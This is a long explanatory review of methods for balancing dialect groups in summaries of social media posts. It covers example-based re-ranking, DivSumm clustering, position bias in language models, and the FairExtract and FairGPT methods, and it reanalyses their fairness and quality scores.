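For the AAE tests, Keswani and Celis drew their examples from 500 tweets, half of them labeled AAE. They sampled many small sets with equal numbers from each dialect and used each set to predict the labels of other tweets, giving each tweet the label of the example it most resembled. They then chose a set of 28 that predicted labels well. The best sets scored above 0.8 on AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average for sets of more than ten examples was above 0.65. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because it is the best of 50 attempts on the same tweets.

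Keswani and Celis describe the dialect labels of the 500 tweets as human-annotated, but this seems to be a mistake. The tweets come from *Twitter Universal Dependency Parsing for African-American and Mainstream American English* (Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor, 2018), whose annotators marked the grammatical links between words. The study used the 2016 model to select tweets for each dialect, taking 250 with an African-American probability of at least 80% and 250 with a white probability of at least 80%.

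The same model therefore supplied the labels used to choose the examples and to judge the summaries. If it mislabels tweets with some other feature as AAE, the examples can raise the ranking of posts with that feature, and the test will count this as a success. One of the AAE examples, "he bites his lips and manages to kick off his remaining clothes", has no obvious AAE feature.

### Results on AAE posts

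The next table shows the percentage of AAE posts in 50-post summaries before and after re-ranking, with α at 0.5. AAE posts made up 11% of the tweets containing "twitter" and 10% of those containing "funny".

| Summarizer | "twitter", before | "twitter", after | "funny", before | "funny", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 10 | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| Hybrid TF-IDF | 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| LexRank | 4 | 22 | 4 | 22 |
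| TextRank | 9 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| SummaRuNNer | 8 | 16 | 6 | 12 |
| Centroid-Word2Vec | 6 | 12 | 2 | 10 |

The share of AAE posts rises in nine of the twelve cases, stays the same in one and falls in two, both with TextRank. For "funny", Centroid-Word2Vec goes from one AAE post to five, which matches the input. LexRank's share rises to about twice the input share for both keywords. The method has no target share, so whether that is a success depends on the standard applied. A share of 22% is too high for proportional representation and far too low for equal representation.

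If the first round had picked an AAE post for every AAE example, each summary would contain at least 14 AAE posts, or 28%. Only LexRank's summaries come close to that, so the first round must have picked posts in the other dialect for many of the AAE examples. In random collections that were half AAE, re-ranking with Centroid-Word2Vec produced summaries that were 40% AAE. Keswani and Celis could raise the share further with a higher α or more AAE examples in the control set.

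The ROUGE scores for these summaries don't measure their quality. No human-written references exist for the TwitterAAE collections, so Keswani and Celis compared each re-ranked summary with the one the same summarizer produced before re-ranking. A perfect score would mean only that re-ranking had changed nothing. For "twitter", TextRank has a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.96 and lost AAE posts, while LexRank has a recall of 0.49 and gained the most.

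Post length may explain TextRank's failure. For "funny", its recall is 0.94 but its F-score is only 0.43, which implies that the re-ranked summary has more than three times as many words as the original. Re-ranking apparently replaced short posts with long ones, and AAE posts in this collection tend to be short.

### Checking the balance without labels

Adjusting α requires knowing how many AAE posts the summary contains. In their survey *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language*, Joshi et al. (2024) note that work on summarization suggests dialect labels may not be necessary. That may be true for producing a summary, but checking its balance still requires some labels. A person could label 50 posts by hand. In *Auditing for Diversity using Representative Examples*, Keswani and Celis (2021) propose estimating the balance, again with a control set.

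Suppose two posts in the same dialect have an average similarity of 0.6 and two posts in different dialects 0.5. A collection that is 80% AAE will then have an average similarity of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58 to the AAE examples and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52 to the examples in the other dialect. Dividing the difference, 0.06, by the 0.1 gap between same-dialect and different-dialect similarity gives 0.6, which is the AAE share minus the other share (80% − 20%). The smaller that gap is, the more any chance variation in the similarities distorts the result.

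In tests on TwitterAAE with 50 examples, the estimates followed the true balance on average. But each collection had 1,000 tweets, and estimates for a 50-post summary would vary more by chance. Checking a summary with the same examples used to produce it would also be unwise, because re-ranking has already selected posts for their similarity to those examples.

### Comparison with FairSumm

The Claritin tweets do have human-written reference summaries, so the method can be compared with FairSumm and its quotas. The groups are men and women, and men wrote 38% of the tweets. The control set had ten tweets by men and ten by women. All the summaries have 100 tweets, so the scores aren't comparable with those for Dash and colleagues' 50-tweet summaries.

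| Summarizer | Tweets by men, before | Tweets by men, after | ROUGE-1 F-score, before | ROUGE-1 F-score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 31% | 35% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hybrid TF-IDF | 62% | 54% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| LexRank | 41% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| TextRank | 62% | 52% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| SummaRuNNer | 35% | 43% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Centroid-Word2Vec | 41% | 44% | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Exactly 50% of the tweets in FairSumm's summary are from men, and its F-score is 0.53. Re-ranking brings all six summarizers closer to an even split and raises five of their F-scores, but none reaches FairSumm's. After re-ranking, Centroid-Word2Vec, which Keswani and Celis examine most closely, has about the same recall as FairSumm (0.58 and 0.57). Its F-score is lower, at 0.45, because its summary includes additional words that the references don't contain. Keswani and Celis counted by hand 56 tweets about the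 drug's use or side effects in this summary, against an average of 63 in the references. They give no count for the summary before re-ranking, so the shortfall may not be due to re-ranking.

An even split is also only one possible goal. Another is proportional representation, which would require 38%, and re-ranking moved LexRank, SummaRuNNer and Centroid-Word2Vec away from that share. In another collection, where men wrote 49% of the general tweets, re-ranking worsened the balance for TF-IDF, which went from 53% to 44%, and for TextRank, which went from 37% to 34%.

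### Who should choose the examples

The Claritin control set shows why someone should read the examples before using them. Four of the ten tweets by men and two of the ten by women are versions of the same sexual pun on Claritin-D, one of the drug's products. These examples raise the rank of other tweets with the joke, though the collection is meant to reveal side effects. In the AAE set, two examples contain the n-word, and one of those is about beating someone up. If a city used this set for a consultation, it would be looking for AAE comments using tweets that few residents would want as a model of how they write.

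Selecting the examples automatically can make this worse. For their audits, Keswani and Celis also built control sets from the posts that best distinguish one group from the other, with a penalty for examples that resemble each other. They warn that such sets may be stereotyped and strongly recommend editing them by hand, publishing them and asking the communities concerned for comments. In the summarization paper, they argue that a person who writes in a dialect can judge better than a classifier whether a set represents it. Reviewing 28 short posts takes an afternoon. The set also needs regular updates as usage changes, and one made for tweets about friends and television may not help much with comments on a bus route.

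Having an LLM write the examples is risky. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) compared the AAE of three LLMs with that of native speakers and found that the models reproduced stereotypes about African Americans. Collecting examples from the web carries a similar risk. Deas and colleagues' annotators thought that 51% of the web texts in which they recognized AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts.

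## DivSumm: clustering and shuffling posts before summarizing

Keswani and Celis had dialect labels for their TwitterAAE posts but no human-written summaries to compare their results with. Olabisi and colleagues built DivSumm, a dataset that has both. It contains 2,250 tweets on 25 topics, including the flu, Thanksgiving, Obama and the NBA. Each topic has 30 tweets from each of three groups, labeled African-American, Hispanic and White English.

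The labels come from the statistical model that Blodgett and colleagues trained on tweets and census data. A tweet qualified for a group if its score for that group was above 0.7. Olabisi and colleagues also dropped tweets shorter than seven tokens. That probably removed many of the tweets with the highest scores for AAE, because these tend to be short.

The Hispanic label accounts for a third of the labels in DivSumm and is the weakest of the three. Blodgett and colleagues added Hispanic and Asian categories to their model because Spanish words were turning up in the African-American one, but the words then moved to the Asian category instead of the Hispanic one. The researchers were unsure what the model had learned about either group, so they left both out of their own dialect comparisons.

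### How people summarized the tweets

Ten volunteers with varied dialects and backgrounds, who did not know about the dialect labels, created the reference summaries. For each topic, two volunteers each picked the five tweets that best captured the main points and wrote a five-sentence summary in their own words.

Each group supplied between 29.5% and 37.4% of the tweets the volunteers picked, so the representation gap was 0.08. This figure must come from shares averaged over all the topics, because five tweets from three groups can at best split 2, 2 and 1, which is a gap of 0.2. Picking 250 tweets at random would produce a gap of about 0.06 in the averaged shares, so the volunteers seem to have had no strong preference for any dialect. Individual summaries could still be lopsided, because three summaries, each drawn entirely from a different group, would have a gap of zero once their shares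 were averaged.

The volunteers often disagreed about which tweets mattered. Olabisi and colleagues compared the two selections for each topic and found an average ROUGE-1 score of 0.315. Randomly chosen tweets scored 0.234 against one set of selections and 0.220 against the other. Because the gap between random and human summaries is so small, small differences in ROUGE are hard to interpret.

### Three ways to prepare the input

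Olabisi and colleagues varied only the input to the summarizers. In the plain version, the summarizer received all 90 tweets in random order.

To cluster by dialect, DivSumm groups the tweets by their dialect labels. It summarizes each group's 30 tweets separately, shuffles the three short summaries together, and summarizes the result. Unlike ClasswiseSumm, it sets no quotas, so a group can again lose its places in the summary during the second round.

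Automatic clustering needs no labels. K-means sorts the tweets into clusters by their TF-IDF word vectors, and the summarizer condenses each cluster, then condenses the combined results. Olabisi and colleagues used two clusters for every topic, so the clusters can't match the three dialects. They are at least as likely to divide the tweets by subject as by dialect. Comments about a night bus, for example, might split into those about late shifts and those about the cost of the service.

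They ran all three versions with three extractive and three abstractive summarizers. They could calculate the representation gap only for the extractive ones, because a rewritten sentence has no group label.

| Extractive summarizer | Gap, no clustering | Gap, clustering by dialect | Gap, automatic clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextRank | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| BERT-Ext | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Longformer-Ext | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
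| Average | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Clustering by dialect made the balance slightly worse with every summarizer, and automatic clustering improved it only for Longformer-Ext, by 0.01. These changes are small, and a difference of 0.03 could easily be chance, since it is about four of the 125 tweets in 25 five-tweet summaries. But the results don't support the idea that clustering makes summaries more balanced.

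Quality barely changed either. For the extractive summarizers, the average ROUGE-1 score was 0.232 without clustering, 0.236 with clustering by dialect and 0.237 with automatic clustering, all close to the score for random tweets. Of the two reference-free scores, SummaQA rose from 0.053 to 0.057 with dialect clustering and 0.062 with automatic clustering, while BLANC fell from 0.123 to 0.117 and 0.115. For the abstractive summarizers, ROUGE-1 rose by at most 0.004 and SummaQA fell. The paper's abstract somewhat overstates the results for both quality and diversity when it describes clustering as beneficial for quality "without loss in diversity".

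DivSumm may also be a poor test of clustering's benefit because its three groups are the same size. Clustering by dialect turns 30 tweets from each group into three equally long summaries, so the second round starts from the same one-third shares as the plain version. If one group had written 80 comments and the other 20, the first round would raise the smaller group from a fifth of the material to half. Automatic clustering could also raise the share of a small set of comments with its own vocabulary, if the algorithm put them in their own cluster. Olabisi and colleagues did not test unequal groups. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues later measured the gap in each summary of the balanced tweets and found that no clustered version of TextRank or BERT-Ext was more balanced than random selection.

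### Putting one group first

Summarizers often rely too much on the start of their input, which is called position bias. This suits news articles better than public comments, which rarely arrive in random order. A city might put online responses first and paper forms last, or group all the responses by neighbourhood.

Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) tested how this affects dialect groups in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*. They gave seven abstractive models the DivSumm tweets in four orders. Three kept each group's tweets together and rotated the groups so that each came first once. The fourth was the shuffled order in which the volunteers had read the tweets.

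Olabisi and Agrawal measured the cosine similarity between each summary and each group's tweets, instead of counting tweets. Their fairness gap is the highest of the three similarities minus the lowest. It is not comparable with the representation gap, although zero is the ideal for both.

| Model | White tweets first | AAE tweets first | Hispanic tweets first | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
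| PRIMERA | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| LED | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| T5 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| PEGASUS | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Summaries were more similar to a group's tweets when those tweets came first. Averaged over the models, similarity to the White tweets was 0.49 when they came first and 0.36 otherwise, while similarity to the AAE tweets was 0.43 when they came first and 0.35 otherwise. The effect was strongest in BART, PRIMERA and LED, whose summaries shared up to three times as many words with the tweets at the start as with later ones. It was weaker in three extractive summarizers, where the average gap was between 0.04 and 0.07 with ordered tweets and 0.03 with shuffled ones.

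The quality scores do not show this. Average ROUGE-L was 0.14 or 0.15 in all four orders, and BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words through embeddings, stayed between 0.49 and 0.51. BART's gap fell from 0.23 when the input started with the White tweets to 0.01 when it was shuffled, but its ROUGE-L score was 0.15 both times. An organization that monitored only quality would not notice that the order of its files had biased the summary.

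Order had almost no effect on Claude 3 Opus, but its summaries were least similar to the AAE tweets in all four cases, even when those came first. Shuffling can't correct that, because position isn't the cause. Similarly, GPT-3.5's summaries were equally close to the AAE and White tweets only when the AAE tweets had the advantage of coming first, and its gap was larger after shuffling (0.05) than in that order (0.02).

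The remaining difference is hard to interpret. Both models write mostly standard English, so their summaries may be less similar to AAE tweets in wording even where they cover the same points. Small gaps can also be misleading, because a summary unrelated to any of the tweets would have a gap near zero. PEGASUS has small gaps, but its similarities to every group are also low, between 0.21 and 0.34.

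### What shuffling leaves to chance

Shuffling keeps any group from benefiting from its place in the file over many summaries, but a single summary can still leave a group out by chance. If someone picks five tweets at random from the 90 on one DivSumm topic, there is a 12% chance that none is an AAE tweet and a 36% chance that at least one of the three groups is missing. Over 25 topics, about nine summaries would leave out a whole group.

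Smaller groups are more likely to be left out. A group that wrote 5% of the comments in a large consultation would be absent from about 60% of randomly chosen ten-comment summaries. A researcher who studies hundreds of summaries can accept this because the omissions even out across them. A council usually publishes only one summary, so besides shuffling the comments, it would need a quota or at least a check of the finished text.

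The results for shuffled tweets also use only one order per topic, so they don't show how much a summary would change from one shuffle to the next. Anyone summarizing comments with an LLM can check this by running it on several shuffled copies. If a point appears in only some of the summaries, whether it reaches the published version depends partly on chance.

Findings on later models differ about how much order matters. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, with each set presented in all six possible orders. Each set had one article in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. The prompt asked for a neutral overview that fairly represented all sides, but the summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. The advantage was modest,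 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore, and Ma found no significant effect on word overlap or factual consistency.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested 13 open models on news from left-wing, centrist and right-wing publishers and found that the order of the articles had no significant effect on quality or fairness. Most of their fairness scores measure the tone and political leaning of the summary, not its closeness to each article, so both results could be right. Results for debates and deliberations are also mixed. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports no consistent order effect in two models, while *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports one in every model except GPT-5. Shuffling takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if a newer model turns out not to need it.

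### Neglect of later input

Olabisi and Agrawal found no position bias when they shuffled the tweets. They concluded that the models favour the start of the input only when neighbouring tweets share a dialect. *Lost-in-the-Later* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory at Portland State University, casts doubt on that as a general rule. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues gave six LLMs up to 50 short factual sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked each model to write about the subject. They split the answers into single statements and used another model to judge which statements followed from the input, and from which quarter of it.

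All six models, in English, Spanish and Danish, drew most on the first quarter of the input and least on the last. The input's length doesn't explain this, because the models can read far more than fifty short sentences at once. When Tao and colleagues shuffled the sentences for 450 of the questions, the amount recalled from each part shifted by only about 5%, so the pattern probably doesn't arise because Wikipedia articles tend to begin with the essentials. The researchers suspect that the models acquire a preference for early text during their initial training.

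This result may differ from DivSumm's because the tasks differ. A five-sentence summary of 90 tweets can only describe general themes, which occur throughout the input, whereas a long answer about one subject repeats individual facts. If public comments behave like the Wikipedia sentences, the model will still neglect late comments after shuffling, but whose comments come late will be random.

Having a model work through its input step by step may not make it use that input more evenly. Tao and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to identify relevant information in each part of the input, explain it and then answer. The final answers included less of the input and were often less than half as long as before, partly because the reasoning used up much of the models' output limit. A higher limit might help, but two models that reason by default, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen 3 235B, also did poorly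 with twice the limit. Only about 55% of the statements in their English answers followed from the input, compared with 70% to 75% for most of the others. In a consultation summary, the unsupported statements could include opinions that no respondent expressed.

Tao and colleagues got better results with a plainer instruction that asked the model to use only the information provided and to draw on all parts of it fairly so that none dominated. With Llama 3.2 90B and 50 English sentences, this raised the share of statements grounded in the input from 70% to 79% and made recall more even across the four quarters. Asking only for balance also evened out recall, but it lowered the grounded share to 62%. Across the three languages, Tao and colleagues report that their prompts improved grounding by an average of 12%.

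They then tried a shorter version of the combined prompt on DivSumm, again with Llama 3.2 90B, telling the model to use only the tweets and to draw "fairly from relevant parts" of them. The grounded share rose from 77% to 83%, and agreement with the human summaries, judged by whether one text follows from the other, rose from 34% to 44%. ROUGE-L fell from 0.16 to 0.15 and BERTScore stayed at 0.86, so the prompt did not visibly reduce quality.

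Tao and colleagues did not measure the balance between the dialects or which parts of the input the summaries used, so we don't know whether the prompt made the summaries fairer. They also caution that their method has had little testing on tweets, since informal writing is hard to split into single statements. Even if the prompt works as intended, the model would use the text evenly rather than treat groups equally. If one group wrote a fifth of the comments in a shuffled file, even use would give that group about a fifth of the summary.

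## FairExtract and FairGPT: exact balance between dialect groups

Shuffling the input leaves the balance of any one summary partly to chance. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues built two extractive methods that balance each summary exactly. FairExtract does this by clustering, while FairGPT checks a language model's selection and prompts it again if the count is wrong. Both need group labels. The researchers ran them on two groups at a time, so they split the DivSumm tweets into three pairings: White and Hispanic, Hispanic and AAE, and White and AAE. Each input had 30 tweets from each group on one topic, and each summary had six tweets. Three pairings on 25 topics made 75 summaries per method.

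### Pairing tweets across groups

FairExtract uses BERT to turn each tweet into an embedding of 768 numbers. It then divides the tweets into fairlets, the smallest sets that have the desired ratio between the groups. If the groups are the same size, a fairlet is a pair with one tweet from each. FairExtract looks for the pairing with the smallest total distance between paired embeddings, so paired tweets tend to have similar content.

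Each fairlet has a centre, the tweet with the smallest total distance to the fairlet's other tweets. The k-median algorithm groups these centres into k clusters and picks one from each, keeping the other centres as close as possible to the picked ones. The summary consists of the complete fairlets around the k picked centres, so a six-tweet summary built from pairs requires three clusters.

Suppose a four-comment summary is drawn from comments on the night bus, and each embedding is a single number, low for comments about late shifts and high for comments about the cost of the service. Group A's comments are at 1, 2, 3 and 9, and group B's are at 1, 2, 3 and 4. The best pairing matches the two 1s, the two 2s, the two 3s, and the 9 with the 4. If A's comments serve as the centres of their pairs, the algorithm puts 1, 2 and 3 in one cluster and 9 in the other. The summary then contains both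 comments at 2, the 9 and the 4.

The two comments at 2 make much the same point because FairExtract looks for similar tweets in the two groups and includes both. A six-tweet summary may therefore make only three distinct points. The comment at 4, by contrast, got in because the comment about cost had no closer partner.

Chance can also decide which member of a pair becomes its centre, since the distance between them is the same either way. *Fair Clustering via Alignment* (2025) notes that this choice can be arbitrary when the groups are the same size. If the last pair's centre is the 4 instead of the 9, the centres are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The algorithm can divide these in several equally good ways, some of which leave out the only comment about cost.

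*Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (2018) introduced the idea of forming balanced sets, called fairlets, and then grouping them into balanced clusters. The method also works for proportional representation. With 80 comments from A and 20 from B, each fairlet has four from A and one from B, and two fairlets make a ten-comment summary. But 79 and 21 have no common divisor greater than 1, so the smallest set with exactly that ratio is the whole collection, and someone would have to settle for four to one and leave five comments out. Large consultations would also take a lot of computing because the work of finding fairlets grows with the square of the number of comments, though *Fair Clustering via Alignment* describes a faster method.

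### Asking, matching and counting

FairGPT gives the labeled tweets to GPT-3.5, an older model. The prompt includes a statement that a fair summarizer selects the same number of sentences from each group, and a request for six sentences, three from each.

GPT-3.5 sometimes returned only part of a tweet. FairGPT therefore matches each returned sentence to an original tweet by longest common subsequence, which ROUGE-L also measures. If the model returned "That bus is full after midnight" for the comment "That bus be full after midnight, folks need it", five of the six returned words would match in order. FairGPT would then put the complete original in the summary, which restores the writer's "be".

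FairGPT accepts a summary only if at least half of each returned sentence matches its original and both groups have the same number of tweets. Otherwise it repeats the request. It averaged 1.6 rounds and never needed more than ten. If that average includes the first request, 45 of the 120 attempts to produce the 75 summaries failed at least one check. If it counts only the repeats, 120 of 195 attempts failed. Either way, GPT-3.5 often failed a simple request even though the input showed the labels, so the exact balance comes from the check.

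A simpler way to get exact balance is to ask for three tweets from each group in separate requests, much as ClasswiseSumm does with older summarizers. With a single request, though, the model can avoid choosing two tweets that make the same point. The results include no comparison of the two methods, so they don't show whether GPT-3.5 did this.

The correction can be very small. On the topic of Chicago, plain GPT-3.5 and FairGPT chose five of the same six tweets. FairGPT replaced a White-labeled joke about the "Chicago Kitchen Clown Bandits" with an AAE-labeled tweet from someone who "dnt wanna b n Chicago" with nobody around. This changed the split from four White-labeled and two AAE-labeled tweets to three of each. Another of the AAE-labeled tweets, about supporting the Bears but preferring the 49ers, has no obvious AAE feature. The balance is exact only according to the labels, which come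 from the statistical model of Blodgett and colleagues.

### Fairness and quality scores

Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues convert the representation gap into a fairness score, F, by subtracting it from 1. An evenly split summary scores 1, and a summary drawn from only one group scores 0. They measure quality with five scores that need no human-written reference summary. One, UniEval, is based on a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about coherence, consistency and fluency. Higher scores are better in every column.

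| Method | SUPERT | BLANC | SummaQA | BARTScore | UniEval | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.525 | 0.135 | 0.063 | −1.788 | 0.391 | 0.732 |
| Random, equal quotas | 0.526 | 0.137 | 0.065 | −1.776 | 0.386 | 1.000 |
| TextRank | 0.527 | 0.108 | 0.081 | −1.852 | 0.401 | 0.727 |
| BERT-Ext | 0.544 | 0.137 | 0.070 | −1.427 | 0.396 | 0.680 |
| FairExtract | 0.530 | 0.140 | 0.066 | −1.801 | 0.411 | 1.000 |
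| Plain GPT-3.5 | 0.668 | 0.140 | 0.065 | −0.642 | 0.434 | 0.698 |
| FairGPT | 0.644 | 0.139 | 0.075 | −0.821 | 0.418 | 1.000 |

The paper concludes that both methods achieve perfect fairness without significantly compromising quality. But FairGPT scores lower than plain GPT-3.5 on SUPERT, BARTScore and UniEval, about the same on BLANC and higher on SummaQA. On SUPERT and BARTScore, its lead over random selection is about five-sixths as large as plain GPT-3.5's. That loss seems acceptable if equal representation is the goal. The quota may not have caused the drop, though, because FairGPT and plain GPT-3.5 also use different prompts. The plain GPT-3.5 prompt includes worked examples and has the model reason step by step.

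FairExtract's summaries are no worse in quality than those of most older methods, but they are hardly better than a random selection of three tweets from each group. FairExtract beats random selection by 0.004 on SUPERT, 0.003 on BLANC, 0.001 on SummaQA and 0.025 on UniEval, but trails it by 0.025 on BARTScore. Its embedding, pairing and clustering therefore do little to improve these scores.

The scores may be unreliable. TextRank, which is designed to find the most important tweets, beats random selection by only 0.002 on SUPERT. The large lead of the two GPT-3.5 methods may come from the order of the tweets. If the tweets went into SUPERT as a single document, its stand-in reference covered only the first few, and a model that favours the start of its input would score high for that alone. Checking where the selected tweets appeared in the input would show whether this happened.

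### What chance alone produces

Plain GPT-3.5 has an F of 0.698, which the paper describes as leaving room for improvement. A method that ignores dialect entirely would get about the same score, so the score is not good evidence that GPT-3.5 neglects one of the groups.

There are C(30, x) × C(30, 6 − x) ways to draw x tweets from one group and 6 − x from the other, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For an even split, this is 4,060 × 4,060, or about 16.5 million. There are about 50.1 million ways to draw any six of the 60 tweets, so the probability of an even split is only 33%.

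| Split between the groups | Probability | F |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 32.9% | 1 |
| 4 and 2 | 47.6% | 0.667 |
| 5 and 1 | 17.1% | 0.333 |
| 6 and 0 | 2.4% | 0 |

The expected F of a random summary is 0.329 × 1 + 0.476 × 0.667 + 0.171 × 0.333, or about 0.70. The average F of 75 random summaries would fall between 0.65 and 0.76 about 95% of the time. Plain GPT-3.5 and all six versions of TextRank and BERT-Ext, with and without clustering, are inside that range. The paper's own random baseline, 0.732, is a little high for an average of 375 draws, so the calculated value is a better basis for comparison.

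So the F scores are not evidence of dialect bias in GPT-3.5. They don't rule it out either, because the gap measures the size of an imbalance but not which group was underrepresented. Suppose a summarizer gave AAE writers two of the six places and White writers four on every topic. It would disadvantage the same group every time, but its F would be 0.667, well within the range expected by chance.

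Counting each group's places across all the summaries would reveal this summarizer's consistent bias against AAE writers. The 25 summaries of White and AAE tweets have 150 places in total, and the summarizer would give AAE writers 50 of them. Random selection would give them 75 on average and rarely fewer than 63. Later research on training language models uses measures that can detect this kind of consistent bias.

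### Combined scores that reward the quota

Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues rank methods on quality and fairness together by rescaling each quality score to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest observed values, and averaging it with the fairness score F.

| Method | SUPERT + F | BLANC + F | SummaQA + F | BARTScore + F | UniEval + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.585 | 0.609 | 0.468 | 0.713 | 0.601 |
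| Random, equal quotas | 0.720 | 0.749 | 0.606 | 0.848 | 0.732 |
| FairExtract | 0.724 | 0.758 | 0.607 | 0.845 | 0.747 |
| Plain GPT-3.5 | 0.737 | 0.607 | 0.454 | 0.817 | 0.611 |
| FairGPT | 0.837 | 0.760 | 0.615 | 0.945 | 0.751 |

Any method that enforces equal counts gets an F of 1, while one that ignores groups gets about 0.7. With quality and F weighted equally, the quota alone adds about 0.15 points to the combined score, more than most of the differences in quality. Adding quotas to random selection raised its combined SUPERT score from 0.585 to 0.720, although SUPERT itself rose by only 0.001. Random selection with quotas beats every version of TextRank and BERT-Ext on all five combined scores, and plain GPT-3.5 on four of them. Yet few people would want a city to pick comments by lottery within each group and call the result a better summary than a language model's.

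The researchers also tried a lower weight for fairness, 16%, which they chose as the smallest at which FairExtract would still outperform the other clustering methods. That choice favours FairExtract, yet it leads on only three of the five combined scores. FairGPT, which they describe as still dominant, scores lower than plain GPT-3.5 on the combined SUPERT score, 0.726 to 0.764. It would score higher only if fairness made up more than about a quarter of the combined score.

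FairGPT's figures are also slightly inconsistent. For every other method, the same rescaling turns the separate SUPERT and F scores into the combined scores. Applied to FairGPT, that rescaling implies a SUPERT of about 0.625 instead of the 0.644 in the main results. If the lower figure is right, FairGPT scores 0.043 below plain GPT-3.5, nearly twice the gap in the main results.

Reporting quality and balance separately avoids most of these problems, and lets readers see how much quality is lost to the quota and decide whether the balance is worth it. Any new method should also be compared with random selection under the same quota, to show how much of the result comes from the quota alone.

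### Balance without variety

Equal counts don't ensure varied content. A summary with three AAE tweets and three White tweets scores 1 even if all six complain about the same late bus. A similar problem arises in choosing opinions for online debates, where one standard, balanced justified representation, requires each selected opinion to represent about the same number of participants. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that a selection can meet this standard and still contain redundant opinions, which is a serious waste when there is room for only a few.

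A dialect group could get all its places in a FairExtract summary and still lose the points that set it apart. Pairing makes this more likely, because a concern that both groups share is easy to pair with a similar one, while a concern that only AAE writers raise must be paired with something less similar. K-median clustering then favours pairs in the middle of a cluster. Researchers could test for this loss by listing the opinions in each input and counting how many appear in the summary.

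Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues did not ask readers what they thought of the summaries. They acknowledge that their scores don't fully capture readability or trust, and they suggest human evaluation. They also leave abstractive summaries to future work. Those summaries contain no extracted text for FairGPT's check to count.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes a possible replacement. The method groups contributions into clusters of similar opinions and compares each cluster with every clause of the summary. A cluster counts as underrepresented if its similarity to the closest clause is below 0.7. This threshold is a starting point and still needs to be calibrated against people's judgments. Like the keyword measure of Shandilya and colleagues, the method could mistake opposite positions on a topic for the same opinion.

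### Checking and retrying with newer models

No published study seems to have tested FairGPT's exact count check on a newer model. Current models would probably meet the quota on the first attempt more often, but the check takes almost no computation and would catch the remaining failures. Later studies still judge a draft before accepting it, but they use other criteria instead of the count.

Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, had Llama 3.1 8B summarize the arguments of one political side. Llama wrote nine versions, another model scored them for coverage and faithfulness, and the highest-scoring one became the summary. This worked better than prompting alone in both human and automatic evaluation. Having the model criticize and revise its own summary three times was little better than a single plain request.

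The method depends on how well a model can recognize the better summary. To test this, Ri and colleagues built 370 summaries with a known number of the main arguments. A language model's coverage scores correlated with the true values at 0.71, compared with 0.47 for ROUGE-L. But in picking the better of two summaries, the model was right 74% of the time and ROUGE-L 78%, about the same given the margins of error. FairGPT's count is free of such errors if the labels are correct, but the number of arguments covered is closer to what a reader of a consultation summary needs to know.

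Results also vary when a model acts as the judge. In the news study by Huang and colleagues, the largest model in each of three families compared the summaries written by all the models in its family and picked the fairest. With Llama 3, this made the political sides more equal without harming other scores. With Gemma 3 it worsened most scores, and with Qwen 2.5 it changed almost nothing. The researchers suspect that Gemma's judge, by far the smallest of the three, had trouble following the instructions. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) used one model to count the opinions in the input, another to compare the summary with those counts, and a third to revise the summary. Its results were also mixed.

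Another possibility is to check the input before the model writes. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that search a large collection of reviews and summarize the results. Such a search can return reviews mostly from satisfied hotel guests even when 40% of all guests complained about noise. WARP places reviews on a seven-step scale from very negative to very positive and compares the search results with the whole collection. If the results have too few reviews from one part of the scale, it can search for more of them. It then selects a set that matches the overall distribution.

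Five language models judged how accurately the resulting answers conveyed how common each view was. WARP came within one percentage point of a sampler that drew the right share of reviews at random from each step of the scale. As with FairExtract, the more complex method did about as well as random sampling with quotas. Unlike FairExtract's quotas, which protect groups, WARP's protect views because its scale describes opinions.

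None of these methods has an option to return no summary. FairGPT repeats its request until a summary passes, so it would run forever if a group had fewer tweets than its quota. *FAIDER* (2026), a method for recommendation lists, returns a list only if it passes a fairness check, and otherwise returns nothing. Because it discards unfair lists while they are still incomplete, it can miss some that would have passed in the end, so an empty result doesn't prove that no fair list exists. A consultation could similarly stop after ten failed attempts and have a person make the selection.

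## Prompts that ask a language model for a fair summary

Adding a fairness instruction to a prompt is easier than checking whether it worked. FairGPT's quota prompt called for whole tweets, which software could count, but a single sentence in an abstractive summary may combine comments from several groups, making each group's share harder to count.

### Tracing words back to groups

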